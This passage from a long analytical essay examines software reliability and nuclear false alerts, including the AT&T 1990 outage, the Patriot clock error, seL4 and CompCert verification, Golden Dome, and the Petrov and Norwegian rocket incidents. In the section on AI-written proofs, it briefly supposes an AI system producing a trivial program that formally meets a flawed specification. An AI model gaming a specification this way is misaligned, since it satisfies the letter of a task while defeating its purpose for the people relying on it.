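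In 2024, more than 30 years after the Cold War ended, Costlow and von Hippel were still arguing over whether an American president should have the option to launch on warning. Costlow defended the option for much the same reason as General Ellis had. Their exchange is not evidence of what the war plans of 2025 and 2026 contain.

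## What later software shows about trust without full testing

The computer scientists and the officials had disagreed first about whether people can trust a complex system before they have used it in the conditions it is meant for. No court in Johnson's cases examined this question, but software written since the debate provides some evidence.

The critics' case gets stronger if a system that competent engineers have tested hard still fails when something about its use changes. It gets weaker if a system works in new conditions for reasons its engineers gave beforehand. A failure in carelessly built software proves little, since both sides expected bad engineering to fail, and years of good service in familiar conditions are also consistent with both views.

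### The telephone network in January 1990

SDI's defenders had pointed to AT&T's long-distance network as a huge program that worked. On 15 January 1990, the network broke down for nine hours. Sims (1990) reported in the *New York Times* article *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* that about half of the network's long-distance, international and toll-free calls did not go through. In a student paper, *All Circuits are Busy Now* (1995), Burke puts the number of blocked calls at more than 50 million.

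The network had 114 computerized switches, and its designers intended that no single switch could bring it down. In mid-December AT&T had loaded new software into all of them to make them react faster to certain messages. Larry Seese, an AT&T director, told a trade magazine what happened next, and *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) reprinted his explanation.

A piece of equipment attached to the New York switch developed a fault. The switch stopped taking calls for four to six seconds while it reset the equipment, and it sent the other switches a message saying so. It then began sending out calls again. Under the old software, it would also have sent a message that it was working again, and the other switches would have double-checked. The new software used the first call from New York as that signal, and each switch that received one updated its records.

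If a second call arrived during that update, the receiving switch mishandled it. Burke traces the error to one misplaced instruction. When the program was too busy to record that New York was back in service, it should have skipped that step and gone on to process the call. The programmer had used C's "break" instruction, which jumped out of a larger block of code than intended. The program therefore skipped the processing too, and a later step overwrote data that the switch needed. Other software detected the damage and shut the switch down to keep the problem from spreading. But when that switch recovered, it sent out calls of its own, and any neighboring switch that received two in quick succession failed in the same way. Engineers stopped the chain reaction by reducing message traffic.

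AT&T had tested the update rigorously, and it had run for a month, including the Christmas rush. Most of the network's long record came from the program that the update replaced. The switches could stand in for one another, but they all ran the same software and so shared the same flaw. Shutdowns meant to contain trouble spread it to other switches. *Time* reported later outages in several regions that a different manufacturer traced to flaws in its own signaling software.

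Burke stresses how rare such a collapse was, so the breakdown does not show that large programs are useless. But it badly weakens the network as an argument for SDI, because a missile attack would be over long before a nine-hour outage ended.

### The Patriot's clock

The Army designed its Patriot missile to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound. The Army expected to move each battery after a few hours so that the enemy could not find it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries stayed in place and defended against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound. On 25 February a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

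The auditors' report, GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), explains the fault. After the radar detected an object, the computer predicted where it would appear next and looked only at that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the time, which the system's clock counted in whole tenths of a second and the computer converted into seconds using 24-bit registers. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the conversion lost just under a ten-millionth of a second with every tick, and the clock ticked 3.6 million times in 100 hours.

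| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting the computer set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds.

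Army officials had some warning on 11 February, when they received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. But they assumed nobody ran a battery for very long, and did not work out how long one could run before it stopped tracking altogether. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

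The rounding error did little harm when the Patriot was used as its designers had planned, but it became deadly when soldiers used the system differently. Borning had made much the same point about specifications. The engineers learned from combat which number to look for, though an optimist can fairly answer that anyone with the Israeli figure could have found the 20-hour limit by simple proportion. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the war, which is much like the way Parnas had said military software becomes reliable. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, so the useful data had to come from Israel.

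### What discipline can achieve

The space shuttle's flight software is the best evidence that such troubles are avoidable. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019), the safety researcher Nancy Leveson writes that it had "an extraordinarily low level" of errors in flight, though she dismisses the legend that it had none. She concludes that the poor reliability of most software is not technically necessary. NASA kept direct control of the work, wrote detailed requirements before any code, tested extensively and realistically, and gave every later change the same attention. The computers' small memories also helped by keeping people from adding too many features.

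The space shuttle's software shows that complex software can be reliable, and Parnas had not claimed otherwise. NASA knew the conditions of a shuttle flight fairly well and met them again on every mission.

Few organizations have matched this discipline, and NORAD did not. In 1989 the Air Force merged five programs for modernizing the Cheyenne Mountain computers into one upgrade. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1991) found that one subsystem's processor was too small for its work and that the Air Force was postponing requirements to stay on schedule, some of them for the second time. It also found that engineers had discovered 11 new problems in getting the parts to work together, and that no single office was responsible for solving them. By June 1992 GAO expected the upgrade to arrive eight years late. Officials were probably right in principle that engineering could fix the warning system, but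 the fix took far longer than they had promised.

### What seL4 and CompCert prove

The best-known advance in formal verification since the 1980s is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart). Its developers completed their main proof in 2009. According to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), the proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of code.

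The theorem is that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification describes. For some processors, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so users do not have to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that a correctly configured kernel stops one program from altering or obtaining another's data without permission.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions on which all of this depends. The developers assume that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct and that 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in the right state. They also assume that the processor works as their model predicts and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. The secrecy proof does not cover information that leaks through timing. Heiser adds that the proofs apply only to a single processor core.

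seL4's developers say nobody has found a functional error in its verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. People have found errors in every kind of unverified code around it. The developers have an interest in saying so, but the comparison is unusually informative because both kinds of code belong to the same kernel.

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into machine instructions. Its developers proved that if it produces code without reporting an error, the code's observable behavior is one that the original program allows (CompCert, *Context and motivations*), provided that the original program avoids operations that C leaves undefined. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what users still have to trust, including the models of C and of the processor, and Coq, the software that checks the proof.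 Coq has had about one critical bug a year. CompCert has also had bugs, some of which could have produced wrong code without warning. Even so, testers quoted by seL4's developers used about six years of computer time testing CompCert, and in its central stages they found none of the errors that they found in every other compiler they tried.

These results are evidence against the more sweeping pessimism of the 1980s. The 3/t bound limits what anyone can learn by watching a system run, but a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried, including those that would arise only in a nuclear crisis. A program's owners can therefore have good reason to trust its verified part from the first day it runs.

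A proof can give confidence only that the program meets its specification, which was Smith's point. The kernel's developers agree with him. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* says that formal proofs establish what someone has stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want". Heiser writes that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect, because those expectations are informal.

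The AT&T and Patriot failures show that a proof can expose code that violates its specification, but can't show that the specification covers every condition the system will face. A specification for AT&T's switches would surely have required them to process every call, however close together the calls arrived, and an attempt at a proof would have exposed the misplaced instruction. If the Patriot's engineers had specified accurate tracking for 14 hours, they could have proved that the program achieved it, but the proof would not have applied at Dhahran after 100 hours of operation. Leveson describes a failure in which every part met its requirements. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, they produced a brief signal, as engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines too early, causing the spacecraft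 to crash.

Size is another obstacle because, according to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Fletcher's team had estimated that SDI would need up to 10 million lines of code, about 1,200 times as many as the original seL4 proof covered. If the specification grew in proportion to the code, verifying it would take some 15 million person-years, scaling up from the effort seL4 took. If engineers could divide the program into independent pieces the size of seL4, it would take about 13,000 person-years. Heiser considers savings of this kind highly optimistic, and Parnas worried most about the interactions between the pieces.

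### Missile defense after SDI

The United States later built smaller missile defenses. In 2005, just before deploying a system that linked ground-based interceptors to radars and ships, the Missile Defense Agency had analysts look for ways the system might launch an interceptor by mistake. Leveson, whose method they used, reports some of their findings with a fictional system in place of the real one.

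In one scenario, operators switched off every rule for dropping old radar tracks. The computer then always had an "active" target, so one mistaken command could ready the launchers when nothing was coming. In another, a command meant for a test could reach live interceptors during the short interval before the computer registered that the launcher had been disconnected from simulators. NORAD's test data had crossed into its live system in much the same way in November 1979. No component had failed in either scenario. It is encouraging that the analysts found these dangers on paper, but each part of the system already had its own safety program, and those programs had not eliminated them.

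Defenses against shorter-range weapons have now seen a lot of combat. Israel's Iron Dome reportedly disables 80 to 90 percent of its short-range targets, and Israeli and American systems have defended against ballistic missiles from Iran. This record shows that missile defense software can work, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, it is not evidence that the United States can stop a nuclear attack. The group cites the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), which found that the existing defense against intercontinental missiles could not be expected within 15 years to cope reliably with more than the simplest attacks by a few relatively unsophisticated missiles.

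One reason for caution is that crews who face repeated attacks can repair their software between attacks, as the Army did in 1991. Another is that a miss does more harm in a nuclear attack. Stopping 90 percent of a salvo of rockets saves most of the people under it, but if the salvo were 100 nuclear warheads, about ten would get through. To have even a 50 percent chance of stopping all 100, a defense would need a 99.3 percent chance of stopping each one, assuming that the interceptions were independent. They would not be independent if the software had a fault like the one in the Patriot's clock, which would affect all of them at once.

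In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a defense against missile attacks from any adversary, including Russia and China. The program, now called Golden Dome, would put interceptors in orbit, as SDI had planned. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly matching the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, the estimate assumed 7,800 interceptor satellites that last five years each. The government would therefore have to replace nearly 1,600 a year. The office said even this system would not be "an impenetrable shield" against a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

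The program's head, General Michael Guetlein, described a narrower goal in September 2026. The first stage, due by 2028, would use existing equipment to defend against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a rogue state, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). New technologies would follow by 2035. SDI's managers had similarly lowered their first goal, and in both programs the lower goal made the lack of a realistic test matter less.

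Critics of Golden Dome have concentrated on its cost and on enemy countermeasures. The software argument has returned mostly among people who want the program to succeed. Golden Dome's first large tests, including one in June 2026, were designed to check the command-and-control software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). This is an improvement on the contractors of 1985, who treated such software as a detail. Gopalaswamy and Dant call Golden Dome "the right program" in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026), but they searched its contracts for the rules for deciding what to shoot at, or for a test of those rules, and found neither.

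Gopalaswamy and Dant also question Guetlein's plan for human control. Guetlein said people could approve everything in peacetime, and the system could move toward "more and more automation" as a threat grew. This resembles General Abrahamson's plan for SDI, and Borning's objection to relying on untried automatic controls in a crisis still applies. Gopalaswamy and Dant want officials to write the rules in advance and rehearse them. Their model is Israel's civil defense command, whose automatic sirens follow rules it has practiced against thousands of real launches. But a false siren does little damage, and officials can't practice on thousands of real intercontinental attacks.

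Outsiders cannot judge how far Golden Dome's engineers have dealt with this, because the Pentagon has not published the design. Contractors have passed ground tests of parts of the orbiting interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. GAO found that the Pentagon was relying on contractors' own assessments of some of the technology for its new missile-tracking satellites. The Pentagon's independent testing office has lost its senior deputy posts, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Congress had a detailed public study of SDI's software in 1988, but there has been no comparable study of Golden Dome.

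### Cheaper proofs and AI-written code

People wrote most of seL4's proof by hand, but language models can now write many such proofs, which greatly reduces the human work involved. In one trial, a fairly small model proved about half of a set of theorems taken from the seL4 project. Engineers do not need to trust the model, because a separate program checks every step and rejects any that does not follow. Likewise, if an AI system writes a program and supplies a proof that passes the check, it matters little that an AI wrote them. Without a proof, AI-written code needs as much testing as any other code, and AI increases the amount of code to test.

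AI has also made unverified code riskier to depend on. In May 2026, according to the OECD's *AI Tools Uncover Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026), AI tools found a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. A system's owners can use such tools to repair it, but an enemy can use them to look for a way in. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three errors per 1,000 lines, which would mean at least 10,000 errors in a program of 10 million lines.

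None of this shows whether the specification is right. Given Smith's factoring problem, an AI system that searches for any program meeting the specification could easily write one that returns 1 and 14, along with a valid proof that it meets the specification. When proofs take little effort, engineers can ask more questions about a design, such as how many hours a radar can run before it loses its target, and some of the answers will expose gaps in the requirements. But a proof can only assume what an enemy's decoys will look like, because that is a question about the world.

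### Leveson's middle position

Leveson takes a position between the two camps on why no false alert led to disaster. She mainly credits "the very conservative engineering approach" behind nuclear command systems, especially the decision to keep software out of their critical functions. Her clearest example is the protection against accidental detonation, for which designers relied on simple mechanical devices and three principles. Roughly, isolation means keeping electrical energy away from the detonators, incompatibility means accepting only a signal that no accident could imitate, and inoperability means making sure that essential parts stop working in a crash or fire.

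Leveson believes, as the officials did, that good engineering can make nuclear systems safe, but she shares the critics' distrust of complicated software for the job. She wants designers to remove unnecessary functions, keep critical systems off outside networks and exclude artificial intelligence, which she says nobody can make trustworthy enough in the foreseeable future. She accepts that designers will no longer be able to avoid software altogether, so she also wants better methods for finding dangerous interactions, such as the method the Missile Defense Agency used.

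Leveson's account fits the weapons better than the warning system. The safeguards around NORAD's 427M, such as the direct sensor feeds and the separate launch controls, were conservative, but the 427M itself was not. She also asserts the cause more than she tests it, and Sagan, who studied the records of individual close calls, gave more weight to luck.

Even so, this is probably the most useful answer to the question of trust. The British guidelines for nuclear power stations also made designers rely on safeguards besides the software. But in nuclear command such safeguards take time to work, and a defense that must hit missiles in their first few minutes has very little time. American planners are also moving away from her advice on artificial intelligence. Senior military leaders see a key role for it in Golden Dome's command and control, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar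 Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

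## What later false alerts show about accidental war

The two sides also disagreed about how much danger a false alert carries, especially in the middle of a confrontation.

The critics' writings imply four predictions: false alerts would continue, they would have causes that nobody had allowed for in a specification, human checks would hold in calm times, and the real danger would come from combinations of events in a crisis. Officials also accepted that alerts would continue and that people would catch them, so later alerts can confirm those two predictions without favoring either side. The prediction about crises matters most and is the hardest to test.

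Not every nuclear accident is relevant to the danger of false alerts. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) distinguishes accidental or unauthorized launches, in which the controls on the weapons fail, from inadvertent attacks, in which a country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires in what it believes is retaliation. Lists of close calls often mix the two. In October 2010 officers in Wyoming lost contact with 50 American missiles, and in March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. Both were serious failures of control, but neither began with a false warning, and any Pakistani radar report of a missile in 2022 would have been correct.

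### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, computers at a command center south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. The officer in charge was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. According to Podvig, the crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But they could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch, and Petrov told the next command center that he thought the alarm was false. Western critics did not know about this when they wrote. For the official investigation, Podvig cites a 1993 discussion in a Russian military journal.

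The designers of the Soviet satellites had tried to prevent this kind of false alarm. American satellites looked down on the whole earth, but the Soviet ones watched its edge at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. At that angle, sunlight reflected from clouds or snow would pass through a lot of air, which would weaken it.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out what probably went wrong. The satellite was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometers up, and from there the sun was directly behind the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Clouds usually scatter sunlight, but at this angle high clouds over Montana could have acted as mirrors and sent far more light than usual into the sensors, with little air in the way. The viewing angle, which was meant to suppress reflected sunlight, would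 have greatly increased it. This explanation is partly a guess, but it fits what Soviet investigators reportedly found, that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting.

The Soviet Union had accepted the satellites for service only nine months earlier, so its engineers may never have seen this alignment before. The year after the false alert, it apparently stationed another satellite over the eastern Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a second angle. The false alert closely resembles the one in 1960, when the rising moon set off the Thule radar.

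Unlike the American alerts of 1979 and 1980, this one came at a very tense time. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders worried that Able Archer, a NATO exercise planned for that fall, might be cover for an attack. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner at the beginning of the month. Petrov still did not expect a sudden attack, and he knew the new system was unreliable. He also reasoned, as he later put it, that when people start a war "they don't start it with only five missiles."

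Petrov's judgment counts against the critics' fear that officers in a tense period would too readily believe their screens. But he based it partly on the number of missiles. In an account for PBS, Geoffrey Forden of MIT suggested that if the reflections had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake.

### How close the 1983 alarm came to war

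In the popular version, told by Kimball (2019) in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* and by Forden in the PBS account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war by refusing to pass the alarm on. Podvig believes that the computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain as far as the central command post of the General Staff before Petrov made his judgment. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on GlobalSecurity.org, contradicts both versions, stating that only one part of the warning system went wrong and that no false warning reached the higher command posts. Podvig's version fits best with Petrov's own recollection, which suggests that the General Staff was calling to ask for more information.

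In an essay for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig counted at least three levels of command above Petrov's center, and he was certain that one of them would have recognized the alarm as false. He also argued that the popular version of the story wrongly assumes the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning. Soviet planners had considered that policy in the late 1960s and rejected it, partly because their radars could not detect missiles early enough to leave time for a decision. They planned instead to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived.

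In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If leaders believed a warning, they could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for such an order. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to fire. Chatham House gives Petrov more of the credit, but it too describes the preliminary command as the step his report may have prevented.

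The preliminary command carried some risk because it would have authorized a reserve command post to order a launch if the post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the country's leaders. However, the sunlight that caused the false alert could not have produced those explosions.

Podvig's account of Soviet procedure is the most detailed, though he relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because almost no documents are public. In a 2000 article, he, Forden and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous", but by 2025 he thought its danger was "somewhat exaggerated". His later view is more convincing because he explains what would have had to happen next. Petrov, however, could not have known what would happen if he confirmed the alarm.

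### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was much larger than any rocket previously launched there and climbed to about 1,500 kilometers. Operators of the Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk thought it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. One such missile exploding high in the atmosphere could have blinded Russia's radars before a larger attack.

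The radar was working properly, and relations between Russia and the United States were fairly calm. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) says that Norway had announced the launch a month earlier. The notice most likely never reached the radar's operators. Norway later changed its procedure for sending such notices.

Accounts differ widely on how far the alert went. US European Command (EUCOM) wrote in a historical note that Russia "almost launches a nuclear attack", and Forden said Russia was briefly poised to launch one. The main evidence is President Boris Yeltsin's announcement the next day that he had used his Cheget, the briefcase terminal through which Russian leaders consult one another about a nuclear attack.

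Podvig doubts this. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Early reports were also unreliable. The news agency Interfax reported that Russian missile defenses had shot the rocket down, but Russia had none in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

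Even if Yeltsin did open the briefcase, it probably showed him that there was no attack. Forden pointed out that Russian satellites were then watching the American missile fields around the clock, so Yeltsin's display must have shown no large launch. Dual phenomenology was meant to allow this kind of check of one type of sensor against another. The rocket was also flying away from Russia. There is no account of Russian leaders sending the preliminary command.

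### The message to Hawaii, January 2018

On 13 January 2018, mobile phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. An employee of the state's emergency management agency had sent it by mistake during a drill, and people waited 38 minutes for a correction on their phones. Tension with North Korea was high, and many people believed the message.

The writer Garrett Graff, quoted in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, considered the 2018 alert less dangerous than the earlier ones because it never reached the military chain of command. No officer had to reject it, so it is little evidence of how well military safeguards work. It does show that a false warning can reach the public directly. A foreign government could also have seen the message and, in a worse crisis, might have wondered whether Americans were sheltering because their country was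 about to attack. Nothing suggests that this happened.

### Old causes and new ones

The prediction that false alerts would continue was correct. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* describes others, some of them from before the critics wrote but unknown to them:

| Date | False indication | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| January 1978 | A Chinese missile attack | Simulated attack data, run for an official visit |
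| July 1978 | A Chinese missile heading for Soviet territory | A simplified border, stored to save computer memory |
| March 1979 | An American missile heading for a Soviet city | A stored reference path left connected in combat mode |
| April 1980, December 1982 | Powerful interference with radars | Radio noise from the sun |
| August 1981 | Powerful interference with a radar | Instruments on a passing research satellite |
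| September 1985 | A missile warning | Failure to recognize a Soviet test missile at an unusual height |
| 2012 and August 2015 | A launch warning | Poor coordination among linked warning sites |

The list gives few references, so its details are uncertain, but Podvig also describes the alarms of January 1978 and March 1979. The January alarm reached every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The warning army's command center canceled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missile was due to land.

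The prediction about causes was only half right. The border error of July 1978 is the kind of error Borning and Smith had warned about. Radar detected a real Chinese test missile, but the computer used a simplified map, so it reported an attack and took 25 seconds to correct itself. The designers had also not allowed for the reflections of 1983.

Many of the other causes were familiar. Simulated data set off the Soviet alarm of January 1978, and a similar mistake caused a false alert at NORAD 22 months later. The false message to Hawaii, sent forty years to the day after the Soviet alarm, also came out of a drill. By then, this kind of mistake was foreseeable. The repetition supports the American auditors' view that these failures were preventable, but it also supports Sagan's doubt that organizations reliably learn to prevent them. Secrecy made learning harder, because NORAD could not study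 a Soviet accident it did not know about.

Human checks worked in the cases whose outcome is known, though not always completely. In the mid-1970s, Podvig writes, a malfunction sent about thirty command centers of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. All but one recognized it as a mistake, and that one, a division, put its unit on alert. The order did not authorize anyone to fire. This is a rare case in which many officers faced the same false message at once.

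### Combinations in a crisis

No known false alert since 1980 has coincided with a confrontation as severe as the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 came closest, but the United States and the Soviet Union were not preparing to fight each other that week, and the alarm did not combine with a second one. The critics' most important prediction has therefore never been properly tested. The best evidence for it comes from the Cuban crisis, and much of that evidence became public only after the critics had written.

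Alan Phillips, a physician who campaigned against nuclear weapons, collected many of these cases, relying on Sagan's research where accounts disagreed. His *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* explains why radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, could mistake a satellite and a test tape for an attack on 28 October 1962. Other radars that covered the same area and could have revealed the mistake were not operating. The facility that normally warned the Moorestown operators about passing satellites had been given other work during the Cuban missile crisis.

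That afternoon a radar at Laredo, Texas, which had just begun operating, reported two possible missiles over Georgia. It had detected another satellite. NORAD's staff thought the report came from Moorestown, which they considered more reliable, and Moorestown did not correct them. By the time NORAD's commander heard about it, nobody had reported an impact, and the warning received little credence.

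These cases are strong evidence that a crisis can cause failures as well as change how officers interpret them. The military had hurried radars into service and moved people away from routine work that turned out to be a safeguard. Failure rates measured in calm years will therefore underestimate the rate in a crisis. But the cases also give the officials some support, because nobody fired even though the two countries were close to war.

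An earlier incident shows how one ordinary fault can resemble an attack. On 24 November 1961, SAC lost all its lines to NORAD and to the three BMEWS radars. The lines were supposed to follow independent routes, so the failure seemed to be either enemy action or an incredible coincidence. SAC's officers ordered bomber crews to start their engines. But all the routes ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. A B-52 flying near Thule radioed the radar stations and reported that there had been no attack.

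Evidence that one side's false alert can set off the other's is very thin. In August 1984, President Reagan joked into a microphone that "we begin bombing in five minutes". According to Gulf News, a low-level Soviet officer reportedly put troops in the Far East on alert two days later, and a superior canceled the order after about 30 minutes. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* describes what may be the same incident and adds that American and Japanese forces raised their readiness in response. However, it calls the incident "very poorly attested". American intelligence officials called the Soviet alert a non-event.

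The rules for judging a warning can also change in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that radar data alone could be enough for a "missile attack" signal when Russian forces are on high alert, though operators might track the objects for longer and apply stricter criteria. In 1995, the lack of a satellite report gave Russian leaders a reason to dismiss the Norwegian rocket. It might have counted for less during a severe crisis.

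Russia's published policy now gives warning data a larger role. Its nuclear doctrine of 2020 listed reliable data about a ballistic missile launch among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the government extended this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks Russia may have chosen the wording mainly to keep opponents uncertain, and may not have changed its procedures. If it has changed them, an alarm like Petrov's would be more dangerous today, because Russian leaders might no longer wait for an explosion.

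### The counts that stopped

A test of the critics' predictions should include American alerts after 1980, but little about them is public. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) repeats a figure from the Center for Defense Information, a research group, of 1,152 "moderately serious" false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week. This is almost certainly a count of conferences on possible threats, many of them prompted by real Soviet missile tests. Sennott used an average of 144 conferences a year for the same period, which comes to exactly 1,152 over eight years.

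The yearly numbers that Marsh obtained for 1977 to 1983 add up to 999. Subtracting them from the total leaves 153 for 1984, down from 255 in 1983. The steep rise that worried critics in the early 1980s had apparently reversed.

No yearly count for 1985 or later seems to have been published. In 2013 Barrett and colleagues still had to base their estimates on the figures for 1977 to 1983. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) introduced newly released records on threat assessment conferences, but only for 1977 to 1980. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether NORAD, which held no threat assessment conferences from 1981 to 1983, then went decades without one or held one every year.

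Official assurances are a poor substitute for detailed records. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), an Air Force officer wrote that NORAD's computers had "performed flawlessly" since experts tested them in November 1980. Bowsher's 1985 testimony to Congress contradicted this, and only detailed records could show which description was fairer.

### Forty-six years without a nuclear war

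No nuclear war has happened in the 46 years since 1980. By the 3/t rule used earlier for software, this record gives a 95 percent upper bound of 3/46, or about 6.5 percent a year, on the rate of nuclear war. The bound covers nuclear war from any cause, so it also applies to accidental war.

If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through 46 years without a war is (1 − p)⁴⁶, where p is the yearly risk:

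| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 46 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 99.5 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 96 percent |
| 1 percent | 63 percent |
| 2 percent | 39 percent |
| 5 percent | 9 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.8 percent |

The record is good evidence against a yearly risk of 10 percent and fairly good evidence against 5 percent. It is little help in choosing among the lower figures, where most of the disagreement lies. Suppose that in 1980 an optimistic official put the yearly risk at 0.01 percent, a worried critic put it at 1 percent, and an observer thought each equally likely to be right. After 46 years without a nuclear war, the observer's odds would have moved only to about 61–39 in the official's favor. Yet the chance of nuclear war in the next 46 years would be 37 percent if the critic was right and less than half of one percent if the official was.

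The calculation also assumes a constant risk, which Borning disputed. Barrett and colleagues built two versions of their model to deal with this. In "Danger Calm", leaders might launch after a false alarm at any time, while in "Safe Calm" they would believe a false alarm only during a crisis. If "Safe Calm" is right, decades without a severe crisis provide almost no evidence about what would happen in one.

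For example, suppose a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 occurs on average once in 50 years and has a 10 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. The average risk of war is then 0.2 percent a year, and the chance of 46 years without one is about 91 percent. The record would look excellent even though each crisis was extremely dangerous. The Cuban crisis is only one trial, and surviving it rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only a risk above 95 percent.

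Other methods have not settled the matter either. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* says existing estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. The research organization RAND found that the US government did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent war.

### Danger or resilience

There have been no accidental nuclear wars, so both sides use near misses as evidence, and they draw opposite conclusions. Kimball writes that "we were lucky" during the Cold War. The risk researcher Seth Baum, quoted in Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, regards the 1995 alert as a sign of continuing risk because it happened when relations were fairly calm. The Air Force officer who wrote in 1985 thought that neither the 1979 alert nor the 1980 one was a significant possible path to nuclear war, because people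 had quickly recognized both as false.

The same near miss can support both conclusions. It should raise estimates of how often dangerous warnings occur, but because people stopped it, it should also lower estimates of how often a warning leads to war. The overall risk is the product of the two, so one near miss may raise or lower the estimate of that risk.

Barrett and colleagues, for example, counted the 1995 incident as the one known case in which a leader received a serious false warning in calm times and chose not to launch. Someone with no opinion about how often leaders would launch in that situation would start with an average estimate of one half, and a single case of restraint would lower it to one third. But if Podvig is right that Yeltsin never used the Cheget that day, the case should not count. Such warnings would then be rarer than Barrett and colleagues assumed, but there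 would be no evidence of how a leader responds to one.

It is more useful to count how many safeguards an alert passed before somebody stopped it. Suppose a false alarm has to pass three independent checks to cause a launch, and each check misses one alarm in ten. Of 1,000 alarms, about 100 would pass the first check, 10 would also pass the second, and one would cause a launch. An observer who knew how far each alarm had gone could estimate the danger long before a war occurred. The 1983 alarm provides evidence about the first check, because Petrov rejected it, but very little about how the commanders above him would have responded.

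Hart and Goldwater's counts of conferences provide this kind of information for 1979 and the first half of 1980. Similar figures for the following decades would be much better evidence of how the checks perform in calm times than the absence of a war is, but they would not show how the checks perform in a crisis.

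## Artificial intelligence in warning: which 1980s arguments carry over

Officers usually recognized a false alert by checking the computer's report against something independent of it, such as raw sensor data or their own sense of how a war would begin. Artificial intelligence (AI) could make the report more accurate, but it could also make it harder to check in this way. Critics in the 1980s argued about an earlier kind of AI, and some of their arguments apply better today than others.

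### The Strategic Computing dispute

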